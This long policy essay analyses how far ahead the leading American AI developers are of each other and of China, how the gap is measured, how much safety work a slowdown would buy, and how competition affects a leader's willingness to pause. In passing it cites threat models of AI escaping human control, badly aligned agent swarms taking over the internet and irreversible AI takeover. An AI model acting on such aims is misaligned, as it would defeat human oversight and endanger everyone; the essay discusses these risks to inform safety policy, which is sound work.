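The administration's case depends on the belief that the country with the best AI gains power that the others can't take back. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei and the administration assert the rest of the argument without showing that it's true. To turn a better model into military strength, a country also needs factories, energy, minerals, engineers and armed forces that can use what the factories make. He would ask whether a particular advantage works outside a test, defeats the other side's defences and will survive the next model release.

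By that standard, a lead of six to nine months doesn't look lasting. Chinese companies have stayed about that far behind American ones, partly by copying them. Leavy's figures for Qwen also suggest that a country can gain a lot of influence with models that aren't the best. Even a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't give America permanent control over them.

The administration's supporters can answer that superintelligence would be different. If AI did the research, a few months might be enough to gain an advantage that a follower could never make up, as the frontrunner does in Bostrom's account. Scher and colleagues agree that an *aligned* superintelligence might give whoever built it "unrivalled" economic, military or technological power. But this helps only a country that can control what it builds. As the technology becomes more powerful, winning depends more on the safety work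 that a race leaves out. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that AI will obey governments.

Amodei answers that a Chinese lead would be dangerous either way. He expects Chinese projects to take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and to be able to dominate democracies militarily if those risks don't end in disaster. This is a serious reason not to fall behind, but not a reason to refuse a slowdown shorter than the lead. To justify refusing one, the administration would need to show that the lead is too uncertain to use any of it, or that a smaller lead is itself dangerous.

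An overwhelming lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects before the advantage became permanent. That risk would grow with a lead of 12 to 24 months, especially if China had no assurance about how the United States meant to use it.

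## How far apart the leading developers have been

Several of the plans assume a lead of a particular length, and those assumptions can be checked against Epoch AI's scores, which begin in January 2023. But in 2026 alone, published estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. The estimates often covered the same models, so much of the disagreement must come from how people measured the lead.

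### Scores, tasks and votes

Because the best models bunch up near the top of any single test, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines many tests using *item response theory*, a method from the study of exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

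Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same theory and can compare models that took different tests, but Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results come in. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 in one version of the data to 146.5 in a later one, although the model was the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, released a new version of its own Intelligence Index in September. When the tests in an index change, scores from before and after the change can't safely be compared.

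Indices can also disagree about which model is better. According to *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from spring 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 54 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53, while Epoch AI put Opus almost four points ahead, which is about three months of progress.

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, then estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the leader can manage tasks of H₁ hours and the follower tasks of H₂ hours, and the best length doubles every D months, the follower is behind by

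D × log₂(H₁ / H₂) months.

If the leader's model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, the follower's can complete four-hour tasks, and this length doubles every four months, then the follower is eight months behind. This measure has no maximum score, but it requires longer tasks as models improve, and tasks that take a person several days are expensive to build and time. Most of METR's tasks are in software, so the measure could miss a lead in biology or persuasion.

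Arena, a website that ranks AI models, shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Users can reward qualities that are hard to score, such as clear writing. But they may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and few of them ask questions hard enough to separate the best models.

Percentage gaps between Arena ratings mean very little. If the leader is rated 1,500 and the follower 1,460, the gap is 2.7%, and on a chess-style scale the leader should win about 56% of the votes. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any model's chance of winning. Stanford's AI Index has used Arena ratings to compare the United States and China before, so the 2.7% lead it reported for Anthropic over its Chinese rivals in March is probably a gap of this kind.

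### From a score gap to months

These are Epoch AI's scores for Kimi K2.6 and for some of the leading American models released around the same time.

| Model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
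| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | **Moonshot** | **20 April 2026** | **151.6** |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, was the first American model to score higher than Kimi K2.6. Counted from that date, Moonshot was five months behind. Counting from the release of GPT-5 would give a lag of more than eight months, which is too long because Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

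The other method converts the gap in points. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year for the frontier, the gap is

6.1 / 14 × 12 ≈ 5.2 months.

The two methods agree here, but they diverged three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap in points grew to 7.8, which converts to more than six and a half months, while the time since an American model first passed Kimi's score grew by only three days. The gap in points is usually more relevant to a plan that involves waiting, because it reflects how far the follower still has to go. But converting it to months assumes that the follower will advance at the frontier's usual speed.

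Either figure could be wrong by months. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put Moonshot at least eight months behind, and a score at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. The gap is less uncertain than this range suggests, because an unusual test can raise or lower several models' scores together. Epoch AI accounts for this by resampling its test results many times and comparing the models within each sample.

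### The first and second American companies

OpenAI had the longest lead of the period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at a little over three months.

A company can lead for longer than any of its models, because it may replace one leading model with another. OpenAI took the top score in September 2024 with its first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. It kept the top score for about six and a half months, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. Google then led for 16 days before OpenAI released o3.

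By the following winter, neither OpenAI nor Google kept a clear lead. Between 18 November 2025 and 5 March 2026, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice. After Gemini 3 Pro, each new leader in those months was ahead by not much more than a point, which is less than a month of progress and well within the margin of error. On 24 February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best released models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within 1.4 points of one another, or about five weeks of progress.

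OpenAI pulled slightly ahead in April with GPT-5.5 Pro, leading Google by 2.7 points, or a little over two months. Anthropic was close behind Google among released models, but it had a much stronger model that it had not made generally available.

In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out about a week earlier. OpenAI had therefore failed to regain first place with its next major release. The ranking doesn't measure Anthropic's lead in months, and both models were too new for anyone to know how soon OpenAI would catch up.

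Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that the gap between the top models was shrinking. So Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart is accurate for the period since 2024, though "a few weeks" would have been more accurate in early 2026.

### The United States and China

Epoch AI calculated its seven-month average by estimating the gap for each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

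A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. Most evaluations take place just after a release, so they measure the gap when it is near its smallest. If Chinese developers set a new national record every three months, the average gap is about six weeks longer than the gap on release days.

CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the best model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2 came out. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

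Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, divided opinion much more sharply. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

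On Artificial Analysis's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out in June, so if it was the first American model to beat Kimi K3's score, Moonshot was no more than about six weeks behind on that index. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects predicted that Kimi K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had got close by quickly copying the new reasoning approach, whereas Moonshot had improved its data, algorithms and training.

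Kimi K3 did worse when British and American government evaluators tested it on cyberattacks. Their preliminary assessment put it significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall and most likely six, partly because its test scores overstated how well it would work in practice. Three months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was six months behind on Epoch AI's index. The estimates of around six months are more convincing than the "couple of weeks" because they cover a wider range of abilities and include some tests that the developers couldn't prepare for.

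Newspapers have often described the gap as closing, and as a percentage it probably is, but the percentages don't form a single series. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared a gap of 2.7% in 2026 with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures look like differences between ordinary test scores, while the later one is probably a difference between ratings. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a record low of about 3% in October, although the AI Index's figure for March was already lower.

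Measured in months, the gap has changed much less, and most of the careful estimates for 2026 are between six and eight. But the frontier now advances further each month, so the difference between the two countries' best models has grown even though China has kept pace. Epoch AI found that the frontier began to advance almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's measure of task length began to grow 40% faster that October. The frontier rose by six points a year before reasoning models, so a seven-month gap was 3.5 points then and is about eight now.

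The gap may also be about to widen when measured in months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This forecast matches the upper end of the estimate Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave in July.

### Closed and openly released models

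Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is largely the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. The published gaps between open and closed models are nevertheless shorter than those between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models had been an average of three months behind closed ones since 2023, and it found a gap of four months for January to May 2026.

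Epoch AI's rules for deciding when a model has caught up explain much of the difference. In its 2026 comparison, it counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if it did better in at least 5% of the resampled results, so an open model could count as level despite a lower score. If open models had to score higher, the average gap would be six months.

The stricter rule, which requires the open model to match the closed model's actual score, also fits the average gap of eight points. The gap's 90% confidence interval is seven to 11 points, which converts to between six and just over nine months. The stricter rule therefore mostly resolves the question of how an eight-point gap could last only four months.

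*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the best open-weight models of 2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

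The institute treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it includes fewer networks than the other test has short tasks. But a model that can carry out an entire attack is more dangerous than one that can do only the separate parts, so the longer gap may matter more for safety. The institute hadn't shown that open developers could match the large jumps two closed models made in April. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 had put the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

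### What the plans assumed

The table compares the lead each plan assumed or called for with the measured lead. Measurements come from Epoch AI's index unless otherwise noted. The latest figure for the gap between the first two American companies is from April 2026 and covers only released models. The latest figure for the gap between the United States and China is from October.

| Plan | Lead assumed or sought | Measured at the time | Latest measurement |
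|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause (2018) | No length stated | No index yet | About 2 months |
| Karnofsky's Magma (2022) | 6 months to 2 years before a rival deploys | No index yet; GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023 | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's race to the top (2023) | No length stated | GPT-4's lead of about a year | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | No length stated | GPT-4 halfway through its lead | About 2 months |
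| Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" over China (2024) | Closer to 2 years than 2 months | Up to 14 months, until May 2024 | About 6 months |
| *AI 2027*, over American rivals (2025) | 3 to 9 months | o1's lead of just over 3 months had just ended | About 2 months |
| *AI 2027*, over China (2025) | About 6 months | 7 months on average | About 6 months |
| Anthropic's Appendix A (February 2026) | "Significant", no length stated | Top three companies within about 5 weeks | About 2 months |
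| Anthropic's *2028*, over China (May 2026) | 12 to 24 months | About 8 months (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C (2026) | 1 to 12 months | About 2 months | About 2 months |
| Amodei's joint slowdown (autumn 2026) | Seldom more than 6 to 12 months over China | About 6 months | About 6 months |

Estimates of the American lead over China at the time of writing were fairly accurate. *AI 2027* put it at six months, and it is still about that. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both wanted a much longer lead than the United States has had since 2024.

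The plans that need a single company to be ahead look worse. Only GPT-4's lead was comfortably inside Karnofsky's range, though Magma's lead could outlast the gap in scores if its rival was slow to deploy. OpenAI's lead in the winter of 2024–25 was barely long enough, and it ended before *AI 2027* appeared. Of the company plans that state a length, only Greenblatt and Larsen's, which allows for a lead as short as one month, clearly covers the present gap.

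### Why released models can mislead

A developer can finish a model months before it releases one, and the delay varies. Suppose the leader waits a months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits b months. If they release equally good models G months apart, they finished them

G + a − b months apart.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 about two and a half months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and a forum poster concluded that China was less than two months behind. A commenter replied that Anthropic already had the much stronger Claude Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter estimated that the true gap was about six months.

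This error will grow if careful developers hold their models back for longer. If Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models lasts, the company will fall in the public rankings even if its best internal model keeps improving.

Developers can also prepare for well-known tests. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models, but CAISI found it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public test of science questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language. Zhipu said GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

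CAISI settled on its tests before it saw the results, which gives less reason to suspect the US agency of choosing tests that American models do well on. Epoch AI agrees that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks its own index may understate the gap for that reason.

Some errors instead exaggerate the lead. The British institute didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also much cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.6. One full attempt at the institute's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the same money. A weaker model with 70 attempts may be a closer rival than its average score implies, at least on tasks where one success is enough.

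A combined score also hides what each model is good at. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models all scored at least 95% on three sets of high-school competition mathematics, which would suggest no gap. But on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

American companies differ in the same way. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on that test but behind it on a set of hacking puzzles. In September, Artificial Analysis found that two OpenAI models did better than Claude Fable 5.1 at answering questions about long professional documents. A company might lead in the one skill that a danger threshold covers while coming second overall, or lead overall while coming second in that skill.

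### Could a developer know that it is ahead?

To have the clear evidence that Appendix A requires, Anthropic must account for models its rivals haven't released. If it compares its best unreleased model with their public ones, it will overstate its lead by however much better their unreleased models are.

According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research organisation, Anthropic has built its own version of the Capabilities Index with hundreds of tests. Most are internal, so rivals who haven't seen them can't prepare for them. But few of the internal tests overlap with the public ones, so Anthropic can't compare its scores directly with those Epoch AI publishes. It would have to run its own tests on each rival model, which it can't do without access to the model.

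A rough calculation shows how long an apparent lead would have to be. Let h be the most progress that a rival could plausibly be hiding, u the error in the measurement, and s the smallest lead that counts as significant, all in months. The developer has clear evidence only if its apparent lead is more than

h + u + s.

If a rival could be hiding three months of progress and a significant lead is two months, the apparent lead has to be more than five months plus the uncertainty in measuring it (u). Two months is a reasonable value for u, since Epoch AI's estimate for open models changes by that much when it stops giving them the benefit of the doubt. That raises the threshold to seven months. Only GPT-4's lead was clearly that long. OpenAI's lead of six and a half months in 2024–25 would have fallen just short, and no lead since has come close.

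Even with GPT-4, nobody knew at its release that it would stay at the top for a year. After six months in which no rival matched it, OpenAI could be more confident of its lead, but half of that lead was gone. A developer that waits to see how far behind its rivals are will usually find out too late to use much of its lead.

The appendix also requires a forecast of how soon a rival could automate AI research, which public tests don't measure well. A company with lower test scores might be closer to automating it if it has better research tools or more chips. Stanford HAI warns that AI is advancing too fast for the tests to keep up, which makes a forecast based on scores even less reliable.

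Embedded evaluators could remove most of this uncertainty for American companies by comparing their models directly. Government testers have already run the same tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off. If evaluators had similar access to each company's unreleased models, they could bring h almost to zero, and an apparent lead of a little over four months would then be enough.

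That still wouldn't cover Chinese developers, who have not let such evaluators in. An American company would have to rely on their released models, intelligence reports and estimates of their computing power. It could reasonably be confident of a one-year lead over China, but not of a three-month lead.

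## How much safety work a lead of a given length buys

Whether a leader has time to wait depends as much on how long the safety work takes as on how far ahead the leader is. By test scores, the leading American company is about two months ahead of the next, and the United States is about six months ahead of China. Nobody has a comparable measure for safety, and people who have thought hard about how long the work would take give estimates from a few months to many years.

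### Estimates of the time needed

| Who | Time | What it should achieve | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 3 months | An aligned model after the vote to slow down | Fiction |
| Bostrom | 6 months | A method for controlling a new system | Illustration |
| Karnofsky | 6 months to 2 years | A safer deployment by Magma | Assumption |
| Amodei | 1 to 2 years | A greatly reduced risk | Judgement |
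| Scher and colleagues | About 5 years | A substantially lower risk, perhaps still too high | Judgement |
| Lifland | Many years | A very small risk | Judgement |

None of these figures is a measurement. Amodei bases his on how much researchers can learn from current models, and he wants the extra time before models reach critical levels of capability. In the same essay, he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in OpenAI's worst incident could take over the entire internet. If he is right, a slowdown has to start almost immediately to gain the year he wants.

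The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which followed the employees' statement of July 2026, gives a numerical example of the benefit of a slowdown. If AI companies go at full speed, they take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Regulation that slowed the companies but kept the United States ahead of China would reduce this to around 40%. The group is highly uncertain about these illustrative numbers. It thinks a slowdown by the United States alone could gain at most a year or so.

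The example helps to explain why the estimates in the table differ so much. Suppose that one extra year accounts for the whole reduction from 75% to 40%, and that each further year removes the same share of the remaining risk. After n extra years the risk is

75% × (40/75)ⁿ.

After two years the risk falls to 21%, which fits Amodei's "greatly reduce", but it takes almost seven years to fall below 1%, which fits Lifland's "many years". The two men may disagree less about what researchers can achieve in a year than about how much risk would remain after one or two. Real research won't follow such a smooth curve, because one discovery could remove most of the danger, or several years of work could remove very little.

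Some smaller pieces of safety work have documented timelines. Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections in September 2023 and had its filters against biological weapons in place in May 2025, 20 months later. That is an upper limit on how long the filters took, because Anthropic had no model that needed them for most of that time. Parrack writes that OpenAI has lost "weeks to months" to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. These cases suggest that engineers can fix a known problem in months, but they provide little evidence about how long it takes to find out whether a highly capable model has dangerous goals.

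No frontier developer has yet made its models secure against theft by a powerful state, so there is no record of how long that takes. Parrack, citing RAND, says developers aren't on track to do it and would probably need help.

### When a slower leader loses its lead

In the earlier example of pacing, a leader six months ahead slowed to half speed, and a follower at full speed caught up in 12 months. In general, if the leader moves at speed v and the follower at speed f, both as fractions of the leader's full speed, they meet after

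t = L / (f − v) months,

where L is the lead. By then the leader has delayed its own progress by t × (1 − v) months, which is six in this case. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Months until they meet | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| The lead is 3 months | 6 | 3 |
| The leader stops completely | 6 | 6 |
| The leader slows only to three-quarters speed | 24 | 6 |
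| The follower can manage only half speed | Never | No limit |
| The follower copies half of its progress from the leader | 24 | 12 |
| AI doubles both sides' full speed after 4 months | 8 | 3 |
| The follower steals newer models and cuts the lead to 1 month | 2 | 1 |

If the follower keeps going at full speed, the leader gains six months of delay no matter how it slows down. It can gain more only if the follower slows down too.

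Copying can have that effect. Let h be the share of the follower's progress that comes from its own work. When the leader slows to speed v, the copied part slows with it, so the follower's speed falls to h + (1 − h)v. The delay gained by the time they meet is then

L / h.

If h is a half, a developer with a six-month lead can halt for a year before the follower catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which implies that h is between one-third and two-thirds. The follower would probably catch up somewhat sooner than the formula implies, because it could keep copying the leader's existing models for a while after the leader stopped.

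Faster progress, by contrast, shortens the delay a lead allows. In the table, doubling both sides' speed after four months halves the delay. That assumption is plausible, since *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic already progresses about twice as fast as it used to. A lead that took six months to build can disappear in much less time if the follower gets the same help from AI.

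It is also hard to know what "half speed" means in practice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth of AI capabilities to the growth of compute, assuming that compute limits progress more than research labour does. That model becomes inaccurate if AI can speed up its own development through better software alone. Parrack estimates that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so a company would have to take away three-quarters of its research chips to halve its speed.

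### Why a month has no fixed value

Two companies with the same lead can do very different amounts of safety work, depending on how they divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities and 4% for other research, such as safety. The company then shifts chips so that capabilities get 19% and the other research gets 11%. By the square-root rule, capability research slows to a little over half speed and safety research goes about 1.7 times as fast. A rival at full speed would take 12 months to close a six-month gap, and in that time the company would do as much safety work as it would have done in about 20 months at its old rate.

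The company could do far more safety work by giving safety all the chips it took from capabilities. Safety's share would rise to 49% and the research would go 3.5 times as fast, so the company would do 42 months of work in the same year. A company that stopped for six months and left the chips idle would get six months of safety work done. The 42-month figure is probably too high, because Parrack's estimate is for a much smaller difference in compute and the company might run out of good safety experiments. But how a company uses its chips could easily matter more than an extra month or two of lead.

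Some of the compute given to safety research will also improve capabilities, because the two kinds of research overlap. The AI Futures Project suggests giving safety research at least 25% of compute, and assumes that this would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. It would require companies to publish the code and results, so that any company using its safety compute to improve capabilities would have to share the benefit with its competitors.

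AI that does safety research itself could fit more work into each month, but only if the work can be sped up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the point that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have. Suppose the work would take people T months, AI makes most of it a times as fast, and a share q can't go any faster. The time needed is then

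T × (q + (1 − q) / a).

Amodei's upper figure for the work is 24 months. If AI works ten times as fast and all of the work can be sped up, it takes under two and a half months, which just about fits within the lead of a single American company plus a few weeks. If a quarter of the work can't be sped up, it takes almost eight months, and even the fastest AI couldn't get it below six. Nobody knows how large this fraction, q, is, but it would be higher if the work required long experiments or new secure hardware. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of progress in physical technology each calendar year would bring if AI did all the intellectual work. The answer would largely determine how fast companies could build that hardware.

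If an extra month late in AI development is worth more than an early one, as Greenblatt and Larsen assume in their roadmap, it also matters when a slowdown adds time. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed limit on research compute adds most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. A rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research has more effect later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two policies.

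Amodei's waiting period is a rule of the second kind. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that waiting 60 days after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. Each new model adds another wait, but researchers lose only part of that time because they still have the previous model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of Claude for the sake of argument. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, and Häggström still finds Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate.

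Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so the similarity between their results and Lifland's doesn't confirm either. If the results are roughly right, though, Anthropic could keep up its 14-day wait alone and lose a little over a month, which is less than a two-month lead. A 60-day wait would set it back about four months, so it would need other American companies to wait too.

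### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

In his October 2026 analysis for Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can do it and keep its lead over China. He argues that it can, because of its advantage in compute. That argument concerns the follower's speed f in the earlier formula more than the lead L. A shorter version, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026), credits earlier forms of the argument to Lennart Heim of RAND and to IFP.

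Parrack begins with the setbacks at OpenAI. A company that works more steadily may finish sooner because it avoids failed training runs and forced pauses. This argument has some merit, but it justifies only a mild slowdown. If a company loses two months a year to haste, it can work about a sixth slower and still make the same progress, as long as the slower pace prevents every setback. Avoiding those setbacks would not make up for halving its speed.

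The next step uses the nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute, which is close to other estimates. Astral Codex Ten puts it at ten to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) at roughly seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six. The conclusion holds across this range, though the size of the advantage changes. It matters more that, as RAND notes, even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a competitive model if it concentrates them.

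Parrack then turns from the national ratio to the 3.5-to-one ratio in chips between the leading American and Chinese companies. More chips let a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But research doesn't divide up perfectly, so he expects the American company to do research only about 1.9 times as fast, and only when both companies have equally capable AI. The American company could then match the Chinese company's research speed with 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as its rival, do research about 1.4 times as fast and still have more than 40% of its chips left.

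The arithmetic is sound, but recent history doesn't obviously support it. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast, their lead over China should grow by almost half a month every month, but it has stayed at around seven months on average since 2023. Perhaps compute mattered less when AI did little of the research, but more likely Chinese companies have made up the difference by copying. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains, a more efficient method that helps both sides equally doesn't change the compute gap, so a follower can catch up only with methods that help it more than the leader. Copying is one such method, since the leader has little to copy.

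Parrack's figure means that a Chinese company working alone would progress at about 53% of American speed, which is close to the middle of the range for h implied by the AI Futures Project's estimates. Both are rough judgements, but together they suggest that Chinese developers get about half of their current speed from American work. If so, Parrack's case depends heavily on stopping distillation and theft. He partly makes this point himself, since he wants to use the time gained by pacing to improve security and says that without it "the US lead can't be relied on".

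His last step concerns the use of AI rather than research. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough for several AI defenders against every attacker. If China put half its compute into research and American companies matched it, Parrack says, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much left for other uses. The 17 appears to come from

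(9 − 0.5) / 0.5,

which allows for only one American effort on the scale of China's entire research. If three companies each matched it, the ratio would be 15, which is still enormous. This is a good reason to think that a slightly smaller lead wouldn't leave the United States defenceless. It is less reassuring if the Chinese models are clearly better, because many copies of a weaker system may not be able to find the flaws that a stronger one exploits.

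### Pooled chips, failed export controls and an accidental loss

One of three ways Parrack considers in which the compute argument might fail is that China might pool its chips in a single project when the United States couldn't, though China would have to take chips away from its own businesses and armed forces. If the leading American company owned a quarter of American compute, it would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China and, by the square-root rule, do research 1.5 times as fast. It would lose its advantage only if it had less than a ninth of American compute. So pooling would considerably reduce the room for a slowdown but wouldn't eliminate it.

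Export controls could also fail while the United States slows down. If a Chinese company doubled its compute relative to its American rival, the ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and the American company would have to work at about three-quarters speed to keep its lead. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, and only in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. A slowdown of a year or two would probably be over by then, but one lasting many years would not.

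Chips that China buys, smuggles or rents could arrive much sooner. In one of its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic imagines Chinese companies catching up because Washington never closed the loopholes. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group says American controls could move towards deals with China or robust enforcement, but considers a middle path more likely than either. A government that wanted to slow its own companies would therefore need to settle its chip policy first.

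The United States might also lose its lead by accident. In the original example, a leader at half speed loses a month and a half every quarter, so if it checks quarterly, it should notice the problem while it is still ahead. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could speed up again if China got too close. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, an American company would regain that month and a half in a little over three months. But if the rival was keeping up by copying, going faster wouldn't widen the gap.

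Recovery would be hardest if China pulled ahead just as AI was taking over the research. Parrack's figure of a 1.9-fold American advantage in research speed applies only when both sides have equally capable AI. If the Chinese company's AI made its researchers twice as productive as the American ones, the company would do research slightly faster even though it has far fewer chips. In *AI 2027*, a developer with a two-month lead does research 2.5 times as fast as the follower, partly because it has more compute. A gap of that size in China's favour would cancel most or all of the American advantage, so a leader that relies on its chips to catch up has to act before it falls behind.

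## Whether competition lets a leader spend its lead

A leader may have enough time for safety work and still not use it, because its best choice depends on what its rivals will do. Economists and philosophers have studied this choice with game theory, which models how competitors act when each picks its best reply to the others.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Later writers usually start from the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). A journal version appeared in 2016.

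Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, where s is the winner's level of precaution. Otherwise it causes a disaster. The payoffs are:

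- 1 to a team that builds a safe AI
- 1 − e to each team that loses to a safe AI
- 0 to every team if there is a disaster

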